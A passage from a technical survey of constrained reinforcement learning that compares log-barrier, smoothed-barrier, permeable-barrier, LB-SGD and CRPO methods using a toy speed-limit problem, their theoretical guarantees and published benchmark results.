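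Liu, Ding and Liu searched a grid of initial multipliers and learning rates for PDO, yet they attribute its failure on Point-Circle to bad initial settings. This supports their claim that the Lagrangian method is harder to tune, but it is weaker evidence that a well-tuned Lagrangian method would perform worse than IPO.

IPO also handled two constraints at once. Liu, Ding and Liu added mines to Point-Gather, with a separate limit on them, and IPO met both limits in all three versions they tried. Each extra constraint adds only one logarithm to the objective.

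### Fewer bombs than the limit allows

Another test loosened the limit in Point-Gather from 0.1 to 1. A randomly initialised policy collects about 0.8 bombs per run, so it already meets this limit. During training, CPO's average nevertheless rose to about 1, while IPO's fell to about 0.25. CPO earned almost as much reward as TRPO, its unconstrained counterpart, and IPO earned almost as much as PPO.

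Liu, Ding and Liu count this in IPO's favour, and in this task they are right. The agent evidently gives up few apples by going round a bomb, so IPO achieved the lower cost with little loss of reward. Costs of 0.25 and 1 are equally acceptable under the CMDP, since both are within the limit, but most people who set a limit on collisions would prefer fewer.

The same behaviour is needlessly cautious when accepting more cost raises reward. The implied multiplier is positive at every margin, so the barrier penalises cost even when the policy could never reach the limit. If the toy robot's limit were 2, twice its top speed, then with μ = 0.5 it would still settle at 0.952 instead of 1. That loses only about 0.01 of reward, but at the original limit of 0.5 the same barrier weight reduces reward by 0.46, or 12 per cent of the best feasible reward. Choosing a lower limit is a more open way to keep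 costs well below the current one.

### When the policy is outside the limit

A more serious problem is that the random policy's 0.8 bombs exceeded the main experiment's limit of 0.1. Training therefore began with a margin of about −0.7, and a negative number has no real logarithm. The published algorithm has no step for this case. A program that evaluates only the gradient will not crash, but μ/margin will be negative, so the agent will receive a bonus for cost.

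Even from a feasible start, a large step can jump over the barrier. With μ = 0.05, the robot's fourth update takes it from 0.477 to 0.538. The implied multiplier there is −1.3, so the next update speeds the robot up further. Ni and Kamgarpour use LB-SGD, a log-barrier method that limits its step sizes to prevent such jumps.

Capping the penalty at some large value makes the penalty flat outside the limit, so a policy that is over the limit has no gradient to bring it back. The CLARA algorithm instead starts with a phase that ignores reward. It reduces one cost until that cost is within its limit, adds a barrier to keep it there, and moves on to the next. In a simulated base station that divided bandwidth among video, voice and low-latency data, the original IPO broke the limits on user dissatisfaction, while CLARA met them. CLARA allows violations at the start of training, and its first phase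 does not help if the policy jumps over the barrier later.

### The smoothed barrier

Another remedy is to change the barrier's shape so that it has a value everywhere. The linear smoothed barrier follows the logarithm until the margin falls to μ², then continues as a straight line with the same slope. As a penalty to subtract from the objective, with m for the margin, it is

−μ log m, if m ≥ μ²

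−m/μ − μ log μ² + μ, if m < μ².

The implied multiplier is μ/m in the first case and 1/μ in the second, so a policy outside the limit now receives a steady push back towards the limit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* and state the capped multiplier explicitly.

Because of the cap, the policy can cross the barrier. In the toy problem, the correct multiplier is 5. With μ = 0.05, the cap is 20, and the robot settles at 0.490, just as it does with the ordinary barrier. With μ = 0.5, the cap is only 2, and the robot settles at 0.8, far over the limit. Increasing the barrier weight makes the ordinary barrier more cautious, but here it makes the smoothed one ineffective. To be sure that the final policy is feasible, a user needs to know that 1/μ exceeds the correct multiplier. The Lagrangian method has to learn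 this multiplier, and the ordinary barrier does not need it.

Yang and colleagues combined the smoothed barrier with a trust region and an extra reward for exploring near the limit. On four simulated tasks with speed limits, their method's final cost, averaged over six seeds, was within the limit on all four. IPO exceeded the limit on three, by 3 to 9 per cent. IPO had the higher return on two of those three, which Yang and colleagues attribute largely to its exploring unsafe regions. The exploration reward, as well as the barrier, may have contributed to their own method's gains.

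*Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the smoothed barrier in CSAC-LB, an algorithm based on soft actor-critic, which reuses stored data from earlier policies. A critic network estimates the future cost of each action in each state, and the algorithm applies the barrier to that estimate. The journal version (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two such critics. The algorithm uses the higher of their estimates because underestimated costs lead to violations.

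The 2024 version makes another change. To avoid the barrier bias, it replaces the margin m in the formula with

1 − max(0, Q_C − d),

where Q_C is the critic's estimate. Within the limit this equals 1, whose logarithm is zero, so there is no penalty and no push. Once the estimate exceeds the limit, the penalty behaves like a barrier placed at d + 1. With the published setting, μ = 0.5, the implied multiplier starts at 0.5 just outside the limit and rises to its cap of 2 at an excess of 0.75.

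The change removes the bias, but it also removes the warning before the limit is reached. The effect depends on how large one unit of cost is relative to the limit. An allowance of 1 is minor if the limit is 25, but the toy robot, with a limit of 0.5, would settle at 0.915. Zhang and colleagues state that the loss of optimal value is at most zero, but a policy can easily satisfy that bound by breaking the limit to earn more. They also write that the penalty grows exponentially under strong violations, but in their formula it grows linearly.

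CSAC-LB performed better in experiments than this analysis might lead one to expect. On the navigation task PointGoal1, with five seeds, CSAC-LB and a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic both learned good policies, but the Lagrangian version deteriorated later in training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of violations in the stored data, which made the multiplier drift towards zero, so the agent began to ignore the constraint. The penalty in CSAC-LB cannot drift in this way because its shape is fixed.

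Zhang and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot to save energy while keeping within 20 per cent of a target speed. CSAC-LB was the only method that learned both target speeds, walking at 0.375 metres per second and galloping at 0.9. The Lagrangian agent learned to stand still. When they transferred the policies to a physical robot without further training, only the CSAC-LB policy could walk, though it accelerated less than in simulation. All the methods shared one set of training settings, so some baselines might have done better with their own. They aim for a good final policy and explicitly do not aim for zero violations during training.

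### The permeable barrier

Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, in *P2BPO* (2024), take a different curve, the softplus function. If φ is the predicted excess of cost over the limit, their penalty for one constraint is

(1/β) log(1 + e^{βφ}).

This penalty is close to zero well inside the limit, close to φ well outside it, and smooth in between. They call the barrier permeable because a little of the penalty leaks into the feasible side. A larger β reduces this leakage. The implied multiplier is 1/(1 + e^{−βφ}), which is 0.5 at the limit and never exceeds 1. With β = 10, it is 0.27 when the policy is 0.1 inside the limit and less than 0.01 when it is 0.5 inside.

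A multiplier below 1 would leave the toy robot at 0.9 or faster. The algorithm therefore also has a penalty parameter χ, which presumably multiplies this curve. It updates χ by the same rule as the Lagrangian method's multiplier. This makes the penalty as strong as the task requires and lets the policy settle on the limit without a barrier bias. It also brings back the delay, because Dey and colleagues start χ at a low value and only violations can raise it. Their training curves are consistent with this, since P2BPO kept to the limit except in the first few epochs.

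They prove a bound of m log 2/β on the gap between the optimal values of the penalised and constrained problems. Like IPO's proof, theirs assumes that a point with zero gradient is an optimum, and it leaves χ out of the objective. The bound covers only the objective's value, so it does not ensure that the policy's cost is within the limit.

Dey and colleagues compared nine algorithms on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25. They trained each with three seeds and tested it for 128 episodes. Five of the tasks show the pattern, with return first and cost second:

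| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | IPO | P2BPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Run | 983 / 2.4 | 1175 / 54 | 992 / 4.4 |
| SafeCarCircle | 1223 / 22 | 1276 / 41 | 1275 / 25 |
| PointGoal1 | 15 / 20 | 22 / 37 | 12 / 27 |
| CarGoal1 | 14 / 21 | 24 / 42 | 15 / 22 |
| CarButton1 | 0.7 / 41 | 6.6 / 143 | −0.2 / 24 |

IPO exceeded the limit on seven of the eight tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the 2019 results. Dey and colleagues object that IPO assumes a feasible starting policy, which is unrealistic for a randomly initialised network. Any implementation of IPO needs a rule for negative margins, and its results may depend as much on that rule as on the barrier.

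P2BPO's advantage over the Lagrangian baseline was small on most tasks. The exception was Humanoid Run, where P2BPO's return was 4,632, compared with 1,496 for the baseline, and neither algorithm incurred any cost. The choice of β also mattered. At β = 1, the cost oscillated much as it does under the Lagrangian method and the return was lower, while at β = 100 the cost fluctuated close to the limit. A value of 10 worked best, and small changes around it made little difference. On CarButton1, P2BPO kept its mean cost just under the limit, but its return was slightly below zero, so it had learned almost nothing of the task.

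## LB-SGD: step sizes that keep every training policy within the limit

A log barrier keeps a policy within the limit only if no update jumps past the limit. With IPO's fixed step size of 0.02, the fourth update in the toy problem with μ = 0.05 took the robot's speed from 0.477 to 0.538, which is over the limit. The gradient pointed the right way, but the step was too long, raising the speed by 0.061 when the remaining margin was 0.023.

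Limiting each step to at most half of the remaining margin prevents the jump. Under this rule, the robot moves from 0.477 to 0.489. Every step leaves at least half of a positive margin, so the margin never reaches zero. The rule is harder to apply to a real policy, because the exact margin and how much of it a parameter change will use are both unknown.

Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022) turn the rule into an algorithm called LB-SGD (log-barrier stochastic gradient descent) in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They designed it for any system that must stay within its limits while being tuned using noisy measurements, such as a factory machine that must not overheat. Ni and Kamgarpour adapted it to CMDPs and proved that, under certain assumptions, it also finds a nearly optimal policy.

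### From recorded episodes to a safe step

Each update begins with n episodes under the current policy, all cut off after H time steps. LB-SGD estimates each margin from their average discounted cost. With γ = 0.99 and costs of at most 1 per step, a cut-off at 688 steps omits at most 0.1 from the discounted total. LB-SGD uses the same episodes to estimate the reward gradient and the cost gradients, crediting each reward or cost to the actions the agent had taken up to that moment. It then combines these estimates into the gradient of the barrier objective, as IPO does.

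The difference from IPO is in the length of the step. Let a be the margin, and let s be the rate at which the margin changes as the parameters move in the direction of the step. If cost changed at a constant rate, a step of length a/(2s) would use exactly half of the margin. Cost usually curves, so the rate may increase along the way. If M is an upper bound on the curvature, a step of length r uses at most sr + Mr²/2 of the margin. This is never more than a/2 if

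r ≤ a / (2s + √(Ma)).

In the toy problem, M = 0 and s = 1, so the longest permitted step is a/2.

Earlier log-barrier methods set the step size using the highest rate possible anywhere in the feasible region. Usmanova and colleagues instead use s, the rate measured at the current policy, which can allow much longer steps. For a typical policy class with γ = 0.99, the bounds in Ni and Kamgarpour are 10,000 for the highest possible rate and 20,000 for M. At a margin of 1, the older rule would allow a step of 1/20,000, while the new rule allows about 1/161 if the measured rate is 10.

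A step can stay within the limit and still make the objective worse. Near the limit, the slope of the barrier changes so quickly that a gradient is accurate only over a very short distance. LB-SGD therefore also caps the step size, which multiplies the gradient, at 1/K. For one constraint,

K = M₀ + 10μM/a + 8μs²/a²,

where M₀ is an upper bound on the curvature of the reward. In the toy problem, M₀ is 10. With exact measurements, the two methods compare as follows:

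| Update | Fixed step size of 0.02 | LB-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.198 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.355 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.477 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 0.538 | 0.469 |
| 5 | 0.657 | 0.478 |
| 6 | 0.732 | 0.481 |

LB-SGD starts faster because its steps can be long while the margin is large. The half-margin rule determines the step size for the first four updates, and the cap of 1/K determines it for the rest. Progress then slows, with the speed rising only from 0.486 after nine updates to 0.489 after sixteen. Steps away from the limit are also small. At a speed of 0.499, the gradient of the barrier objective is about −45, but one update slows the robot by only about 0.0001.

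With real data, LB-SGD computes the step from pessimistic values, using the lower end of the confidence interval for the margin and the upper end for the rate s. If the estimated margin were 0.023 with a possible error of 0.01, the robot could move by at most 0.0065. Training ends when the estimated gradient of the barrier objective has length at most μ/2, or after a fixed number of updates.

### Why errors in the margin matter more

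The barrier contributes the cost gradient times the implied multiplier μ/a, where a is the margin. Any error in the cost gradient is scaled by the same multiplier, while a small error in the margin changes the multiplier by about μ/a² per unit of error. With μ = 0.05 and a = 0.01, the multiplier is 5. An error of 0.001 in the cost gradient then shifts the update direction by 0.005, while an error of the same size in the margin moves the multiplier to about 4.5 or 5.6, a shift roughly 100 times as large.

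The imbalance grows as the barrier weight μ shrinks, because the policy then settles at a margin roughly proportional to μ. Usmanova and colleagues need cost gradients with errors of order μ, but margins with errors of order μ², to keep the barrier gradient accurate to within about μ. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, so the margins require on the order of 1/μ⁴ episodes per update, while the gradients alone would require only 1/μ². Halving μ therefore multiplies the episodes per update by 16.

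Noise in the margin estimate also biases the multiplier. Suppose the true margin is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.005 half the time and 0.015 otherwise. The estimates are correct on average, but the multiplier is either 10 or 3.3, which averages 6.7 instead of 5. An estimate close to zero produces a very large multiplier, and a negative estimate reverses its sign. In their experiments, Usmanova and colleagues replace any estimated margin below a small positive threshold with that threshold.

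Ni and Kamgarpour measured these effects by testing batches of 100 to 3,000 episodes at various distances from the limit. The closer the policy was to the limit, the more episodes LB-SGD needed for an accurate gradient and step size. Small batches made the gradients noisier and the steps shorter, so a lack of data makes training slower and less reliable.

### The guarantee

Besides the feasibility of every training policy, which holds with probability at least 1 − mTδ for m constraints and T updates, the theorem in Ni and Kamgarpour covers reward. With the same probability, the final policy's reward falls short of the best feasible reward by at most the sum of four terms, up to constant factors:

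- μ ln(1/μ), from the barrier;
- μ/ω, where a small ω means that some parameter changes hardly affect behaviour;
- √ε_bias / (ℓ^m (1 − γ)^(2m+1)), from the limits of the policy class;
- the starting policy's shortfall times exp(−CωTμ²), which fades as training continues.

The assumptions below define ω, ℓ and ε_bias, and C is a constant that does not depend on T.

Feasibility follows from the half-margin rule, because the first policy is feasible and each update leaves at least half of every margin unless an estimate was misleading. However, twenty halvings would cut a margin to about a millionth of its size. The policy would still be feasible, but the number of episodes needed for an accurate update grows as 1/a⁴, so training would stop.

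Ni and Kamgarpour therefore also prove that every margin stays above cμ, for some constant c. Once a margin is small enough, the barrier outweighs the reward in the update and pushes the policy back. With several constraints, this push may enlarge one small margin while shrinking another, but the product of the small margins does not fall. Since the proof controls only this product, the bound for any single margin weakens quickly as constraints are added. By their formula, c is at most about 0.11 with one constraint, 0.005 with two and 0.0001 with three.

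### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires a starting policy with a known positive margin on every constraint. A user can estimate a candidate's margins from sample runs, but running an infeasible candidate breaks the limit.

The policy's action probabilities must also change smoothly with its parameters, because the bounds on slope and curvature depend on it. This condition is the easiest to check, and it holds for softmax policies, which score every action and convert the scores into probabilities, and for Gaussian policies with clipped actions. Ni and Kamgarpour calculate the necessary constants directly for simple policy classes and estimate them from episodes for others.

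Near the limit, the policy must have a way back. The extended Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition requires that, at every policy close to one or more limits, a single direction of parameter change increases all the small margins at a rate of at least ℓ. An example from Ni and Kamgarpour shows what can happen otherwise. It has two parameters, x and y, and the task is to make y as small as possible subject to

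y³ + x ≥ 0 and y³ − 2x ≥ 0.

The feasible region is a corridor that narrows to a point at x = y = 0, which is also the optimum. There, increasing x raises one constraint's margin and lowers the other's. With a barrier weight of μ, the best point has margins of 162μ³ and 324μ³. For μ = 0.01, these are about 0.00016 and 0.00032, far smaller than the barrier weight. In general, without the condition, the number of episodes per update required by the paper's bound grows as exp(4/μ), which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ at μ = 0.1.

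They describe the condition as trivially satisfied when there is only one constraint, which seems too generous. No second constraint can conflict with the first, but the cost gradient must still not vanish near the limit. It can nearly vanish when a softmax policy is close to deterministic, because even large changes in the scores barely affect the policy's behaviour. Ni and Kamgarpour show that a weaker, standard form of the condition is enough if the feasible parameters form a closed and bounded set, which a user can arrange by restricting the parameters' range.

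The condition has to hold within a certain distance of the limit, and that distance is also unknown in practice. The theorem requires μ to be no larger than this distance, which the LB-SGD paper acknowledges is generally infeasible to calculate. The paper argues that a larger μ is still safe, because the policies then keep a margin proportional to the distance instead of to μ.

These three assumptions are enough for the safety guarantee. The other two concern reward. If they fail, the final policy may perform poorly, but the proof that every policy is feasible still holds.

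Relaxed Fisher non-degeneracy requires every parameter change that affects behaviour to affect it noticeably. The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the action probabilities respond to each change, and its smallest non-zero eigenvalue must be at least ω for every feasible policy. For a policy that chooses between two actions with a single score, this eigenvalue is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one action. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. Softmax policies, including those computed by neural networks, therefore fail the condition as they become deterministic. Restricting the parameters restores the condition but rules out nearly deterministic policies, which may be the best ones. Gaussian policies satisfy the condition. For other classes, a user can estimate the matrix for the current policy but not for every policy that training might reach.

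Bounded transfer error concerns what the policy class can represent. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. Gradient training can favour advantageous actions only as far as the policy's parameters allow, and ε_bias is an upper bound on the resulting mismatch over the states the optimal policy visits. ε_bias is zero for a softmax policy with a separate score for every state and action, and richer neural networks reduce it. Measuring it directly requires knowing the optimal policy.

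Together, these last two assumptions fill a gap in the argument for IPO, which treats a point with zero gradient as an optimum. Under them, Ni and Kamgarpour prove that a policy's shortfall in reward is at most

mμ + (√ε_bias / (1 − γ)) (1 + Σ μ/aᵢ) + (constant/ω) × (length of the barrier gradient),

where aᵢ is the margin on constraint i. If ε_bias is zero and the barrier gradient vanishes, only mμ remains, which is the barrier bias that Liu and colleagues claimed for IPO. A low peak in the reward can then no longer trap training far below the best feasible reward. Without such assumptions, Usmanova and colleagues guarantee only an approximately stationary point, which may be such a peak.

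### The cost in samples

Safe exploration requires many more samples, at least in the proofs. Ni and Kamgarpour compare how many samples different algorithms need to come within ε of the best reward. All except LB-SGD and the switching method CRPO are primal-dual. A "simulator" here can start from any state and action, which a physical robot generally cannot.

| Algorithm | Order of samples | Guarantee on the limit | Policy class | Simulator |
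|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD | ε⁻² | Average excess at most of order ε | Softmax | Yes |
| PD-ANPG | ε⁻³ | Average excess at most of order ε | Fisher non-degenerate | Yes |
| C-NPG-PDA | ε⁻⁴ | No excess on average | Fisher non-degenerate | No |
| PD-NAC | ε⁻⁶ | Average excess at most of order ε | Softmax | No |
| CRPO | ε⁻⁶ | Average excess at most of order ε | Neural softmax | Yes |
| LB-SGD | ε⁻⁶ | Every iterate feasible, with high probability | Relaxed Fisher non-degenerate | No |
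| RPG-PD | ε⁻¹⁴ | Final policy feasible | Log-linear | Yes |

For ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, PD-ANPG needs a thousand samples, C-NPG-PDA ten thousand and LB-SGD a million. The gap between PD-ANPG and LB-SGD is partly due to PD-ANPG's use of a simulator. C-NPG-PDA is the fairest comparison because it learns without a simulator and covers a similar policy class. LB-SGD needs more samples than C-NPG-PDA by a factor of ε⁻², but it keeps every iterate within the limit rather than meeting the limit only on average. Unlike the other methods, LB-SGD also requires a feasible starting policy.

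The exponent of 6 comes from the step-size and accuracy requirements. Training takes on the order of 1/μ² updates, ignoring logarithms, with 1/μ⁴ episodes in each, so halving μ requires about 64 times as many episodes. In the more general setting that Usmanova and colleagues study, LB-SGD needs on the order of ε⁻⁷ measurements to reach an approximately stationary point, or ε⁻⁶ if the objective and constraints are convex. They compare the first figure with a known lower bound of ε⁻⁴ for non-convex problems without safety constraints, and conclude that safety increases the number of measurements by a factor of ε⁻³. The LB-SGD figures are upper bounds, so a better algorithm or proof might reduce them. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether safe exploration inherently requires this many samples.

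When only costs and rewards can be measured, LB-SGD estimates their gradients by trying nearby parameters. The number of measurements it needs then grows with the square of the number of parameters. The trial points must also be feasible, so Usmanova and colleagues draw them from a small sphere around the current point rather than from a Gaussian distribution, which could occasionally produce a point far outside the limit. ZO-LBPG, a log-barrier method for learning from human feedback, also works without measured gradients.

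The constants are a more immediate obstacle than the exponent. Ni and Kamgarpour's sample bound contains the factor (1 − γ)^(−10−12m), which is 10⁴⁴ for one constraint (m = 1) and γ = 0.99. A steep cost gradient near the limit can offset part of this factor, but at least 10²⁰ remains. No one could collect that many samples, so users have to choose the batch size by experiment, and the proven probability of feasibility no longer applies.

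### Results on a grid

Ni and Kamgarpour tested LB-SGD on a six-by-six grid in which an agent had to reach a goal cell while limiting its visits to two forbidden areas. The agent moved in its chosen direction 90 per cent of the time and otherwise in a different direction chosen at random. Each visit to a forbidden area incurred a cost of 10. With a discount factor of 0.7, the expected discounted cost for each area had a limit of 2. They used a barrier weight of 0.01 and 3,000 episodes per update, and compared LB-SGD with IPO and the primal-dual method RPG-PD over ten random seeds.

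All three methods kept their typical training policies within the limits. IPO and RPG-PD needed hand-tuned step sizes to do so, and larger steps could break the limits. LB-SGD calculated its own step sizes, but users still had to choose the barrier weight and the number of episodes. With well-tuned steps, IPO learned faster than LB-SGD on this task and came closer to the optimal reward.

After 4,000 updates, LB-SGD was about 0.02 from the limit and RPG-PD about 0.5. But RPG-PD used only 800 episodes per update, so it had run 3.2 million episodes, compared with 12 million for LB-SGD. Ni and Kamgarpour had also tightened RPG-PD's limits by 0.1 to make its final policy safe, which accounts for some of its distance from the limit. They conclude that LB-SGD uses samples more efficiently, in line with the theory, but the experiment shows only that it got closer to the limit in the same number of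 updates.

The experiment also did not meet the theorem's conditions. With these settings and δ = 0.01, the formula in the proof requires more than 10²³ episodes per update, even with the most favourable value of ℓ. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that estimation errors can occasionally lead any of the three methods, including LB-SGD, to an infeasible policy. Sometimes the next update restores feasibility without intervention. When it doesn't, Ni and Kamgarpour return to an earlier policy, collect more episodes there and take a smaller step. This repair is sensible, but it starts only after training has produced an infeasible policy, which the method was meant to prevent.

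### Results outside reinforcement learning

Usmanova and colleagues compared LB-SGD with two methods based on Bayesian optimisation, SafeOpt and LineBO. SafeOpt fits a statistical model to past measurements and tries only points the model predicts to be safe with high probability. It can find the global optimum, but the computation it needs may grow exponentially with the number of parameters. LineBO reduces the computation by searching along one line at a time.

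They used two standard kinds of test problem with the optimum on the boundary of the feasible region. One was a quadratic function with linear constraints, and the other was the Rosenbrock function, a common non-convex benchmark, with quadratic constraints. The average running times in seconds were:

| Problem and number of parameters | SafeOpt | LineBO | LB-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, 2 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 0.4 |
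| Quadratic, 4 | 212.5 | 40.8 | 0.8 |
| Rosenbrock, 2 | 27.0 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| Rosenbrock, 4 | 63.0 | 13.3 | 0.3 |

For problems with more than two parameters, the experiments used a faster, approximate version of SafeOpt, so the exact version would presumably have taken even longer. With four parameters, LB-SGD also needed fewer measurements than SafeOpt and LineBO on the quadratic problem. On the Rosenbrock problem, it did better than SafeOpt and about as well as LineBO. Unlike SafeOpt, LB-SGD finds only a local optimum.

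LB-SGD used one to three measurements at each step in these tests, far fewer than its theory would suggest. On the quadratic problem, the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.001, so even a single measurement was quite accurate. The total cost of an episode in reinforcement learning usually varies much more. Usmanova and colleagues also applied LB-SGD to a high-dimensional reinforcement learning problem and report that it was effective at minimising constraint violations. This is a weaker claim than their theorem that all the iterates are feasible with high probability.

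## CRPO: switching between reward steps and cost steps

LB-SGD keeps its training policies within the limit by taking short steps and running very large batches of episodes. Switching methods are much simpler and use neither a barrier nor a multiplier. At each update, they take either a reward step or a cost step, depending on the current policy's estimated cost. Xu, Liang and Lan (2021) brought this rule to reinforcement learning with their algorithm, constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO). The rule dates from the 1960s, and the argument for why it works has changed little since.

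### Polyak's rule

The Soviet mathematician Boris Polyak published the rule in *A general method for solving extremal problems* (1967). His method minimises a convex function f(x) subject to a convex constraint g(x) ≤ 0. While g(x) is at most a small tolerance η, the method takes steps intended to lower f. When g(x) exceeds η, it takes a step intended to lower g, regardless of the effect on f. If there are several constraints, g(x) can be the largest of the constraint functions at x.

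The steps use subgradients, which extend the idea of a gradient to functions with kinks, such as |x|. A step against a subgradient does not always lower the function, as Polyak notes in a survey for *Nonsmooth Optimization* (Lemarechal and Mifflin, 1978). The proof of convergence instead follows the distance to the best feasible point, x*. With step size β and subgradient s,

|x_new − x*|² = |x − x*|² − 2β s·(x − x*) + β²|s|².

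Because g is convex and g(x*) is at most zero, s·(x − x*) exceeds η whenever g(x) does. So although a cost step ignores f, it reduces the squared distance from x to the optimum x* by at least 2βη − β²|s|², which is positive for small β. A small enough reward step also brings x closer to x*, unless x already scores at least as well as x*. Polyak proved convergence for step sizes that shrink to zero but add up to infinity.

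*Algorithms for Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints* (Lan and Zhou, 2016) extended the rule to functions that can only be sampled. Its method, cooperative stochastic approximation, estimates g at each update, compares the estimate with the tolerance, and follows a sampled gradient of either f or g. It returns a weighted average of all the points that passed the test, whereas Polyak's method returns the best of them. Since g is convex, its value at the average point is no higher than the weighted average of its values at those points, so the average point is also within the tolerance.

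If g is known exactly, N updates with suitable settings bring both the expected shortfall in f and the constraint violation down to at most

4D(M_f + M_g)/√N,

where D measures the size of the search region and M_f and M_g are bounds on the slopes of f and g. This has the same order as the best possible rate for convex problems without noise. If the user also has to estimate g, the violation can exceed the tolerance by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of samples per estimate. Lan and Zhou emphasise that their method needs no estimate of the multiplier.

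### The algorithm

CRPO applies the same rule to a CMDP with any number of constraints:

1. Estimate the current policy's total reward and each of its total costs.
2. If every cost estimate is at most its limit plus the tolerance η, store the policy and take one step that raises reward.
3. Otherwise, choose any cost whose estimate is too high and take one step that lowers it.
4. After T updates, return one of the stored policies at random.

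CRPO returns one of its stored policies at random, whereas Lan and Zhou return an average. The cost of a neural network policy is not convex in the network's parameters, so averaging the parameters of two acceptable policies could produce an unacceptable one. A random draw avoids this problem, and its expected cost equals the average cost of the stored policies.

Each step can use any standard policy optimiser, including natural policy gradient, TRPO and PPO, so CRPO is about as easy to program as ordinary reinforcement learning. It has no multiplier, and so no initial value or learning rate to set for one. Unlike barrier methods, it does not need a feasible starting policy. If the toy robot started at a speed of 0.9, CRPO would take about 19 cost steps of 0.02 before its first reward step.

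### An immediate response that still breaks the limit

Xu and colleagues argue that CRPO responds faster than the Lagrangian method because it switches as soon as the cost estimate is too high. CRPO does respond faster in the toy problem, but the faster response does not make the policies feasible.

The robot starts at x = 0, and the tolerance and step size are both 0.02. A reward step adds 0.02(10 − 10x) to its speed, and a cost step subtracts 0.02.

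| Step | Speed x | Next update |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.488 | reward |
| 4 | 0.590 | cost |
| 5 | 0.570 | cost |
| 6 | 0.550 | cost |
| 7 | 0.530 | cost |
| 8 | 0.510 | reward |
| 9 | 0.608 | cost |
| 14 | 0.508 | reward |
| 15 | 0.607 | cost |

Under CRPO, the robot breaks the speed limit at step 4 and slows down on the next update, whereas under the Lagrangian method it kept accelerating until step 9 and reached 0.81. At step 8 its speed is within the tolerance again, so CRPO takes another reward step and the speed jumps to 0.608. The cycle then repeats every six updates. From step 4 onwards, the speed stays above the limit of 0.5, though only slightly at its lowest.

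The Lagrangian method had larger violations, but they died out. Its first overshoot lasted 16 iterates, with a total excess of 3.09. CRPO's total excess passes 3.09 by step 62 and keeps growing by about 0.3 per cycle.

CRPO does not make exploration safe, because it checks the cost of the current policy but not the cost of the policy that the next step will produce. Near the limit, a reward step raises the robot's speed by about 0.1, five times the tolerance. With smaller steps, the speed would settle around 0.52, the limit plus the tolerance, so most iterates would still be over the limit.

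A lower switching threshold could prevent the violations here. If CRPO took reward steps only at speeds up to 0.375, no reward step would take the robot past 0.5. Calculating this threshold requires knowing how far a reward step can raise the cost. LB-SGD uses the same information to set its step sizes.

The toy run also shows that CRPO is closely related to the Lagrangian method. Each cycle has one reward step and five cost steps. Together they act roughly like a single step on reward minus five times the cost, and 5 is the correct Lagrange multiplier. The ratio of cost steps to reward steps therefore approximates the multiplier, although CRPO never calculates it. CRPO's policy keeps moving back and forth because it alternates between reward and cost steps, whereas the Lagrangian method combines the two in every update.

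With plain gradient steps, CRPO is also sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying the toy rewards by 10 would make each reward step ten times as long, enough to take the robot from the limit to its top speed in one update. TRPO avoids this problem by limiting how much the policy can change in each update. If reward steps and cost steps both had a fixed length of 0.02, the robot's speed would not exceed 0.54.

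### What the theorems guarantee

CRPO's first theorem covers tabular policies, which are softmax policies with a separate score for every state and action. For these policies, a reward step using the natural policy gradient adds to each action's score an amount proportional to the estimated future reward after that action, and a cost step subtracts an amount proportional to the estimated future cost.

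Let |S| and |A| be the numbers of states and actions. With suitable step sizes, tolerance and accuracy, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the returned policy's expected shortfall in reward and expected excess over each limit are both at most of order

√(|S||A|) / ((1 − γ)^1.5 √T).

Quadrupling the number of updates therefore halves both bounds. The probability accounts for errors in the estimates, and the expectation averages over the random choice of stored policy.

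Xu and colleagues describe this result as the first proof that a method without multipliers converges to the best feasible policy of a CMDP. The proof allows any starting policy and assumes only that a best policy meeting the limits exists, not that some policy meets them with a positive margin. The theorem can therefore handle a limit of zero collisions, which a log barrier cannot, although the returned policy may exceed zero by the tolerance and the estimation error.

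The guarantee on cost is stronger than its wording suggests, because CRPO tests each policy before storing it. Every stored policy is therefore within the tolerance, apart from estimation error, and high and low costs cannot cancel out as they can in many Lagrangian guarantees. But the theorem does not limit the costs of policies that fail the test, though the agent has to run them during training.

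The guarantee on reward holds only on average. In the toy problem, CRPO stores 20 of the first 100 iterates, with an average reward of 3.43 and an average cost of 0.455. Sixteen have speeds just above 0.5, and the other four come from the first few steps. A random draw from the 20 has a one in twenty chance of returning the initial policy, under which the robot does not move. Returning the stored policy with the highest estimated reward would be a sensible alternative, close to what Polyak's method does.

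The theorem's constants are far from practical. Suppose a grid has 36 cells and four possible moves, the discount factor is 0.99, and rewards and costs are between 0 and 1 per step, so the total discounted cost can reach 100. If training starts from a policy that chooses moves uniformly at random, reaching a tolerance of 1 takes about 40 billion updates according to the formula in the proof. Each update also requires its own long run of value estimation.

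A second theorem covers policies computed by a neural network with one hidden layer of m units. Training changes only the weights into that layer. Both bounds become, apart from a logarithmic factor,

1/((1 − γ)√T) + 1/((1 − γ)^2.5 m^(1/8)).

The first term shrinks with more updates, but the second shrinks only with a wider network. Ignoring the discount factor, m^(−1/8) is about 0.55 at a width of 128 and falls to 0.1 only at a width of 100 million. The theorem also assumes that a very wide network of this type can represent the value functions of all the policies.

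Much of CRPO's sample count comes from the width requirement. To reach an error of ε, CRPO needs on the order of ε⁻² updates. Accurate value estimates require a width of order ε⁻⁸, and the number of estimation steps per update grows with the square root of the width, as ε⁻⁴. Multiplying the number of updates by the steps per update gives the ε⁻⁶ that Ni and Kamgarpour list for CRPO.

### Why the proof has two cases

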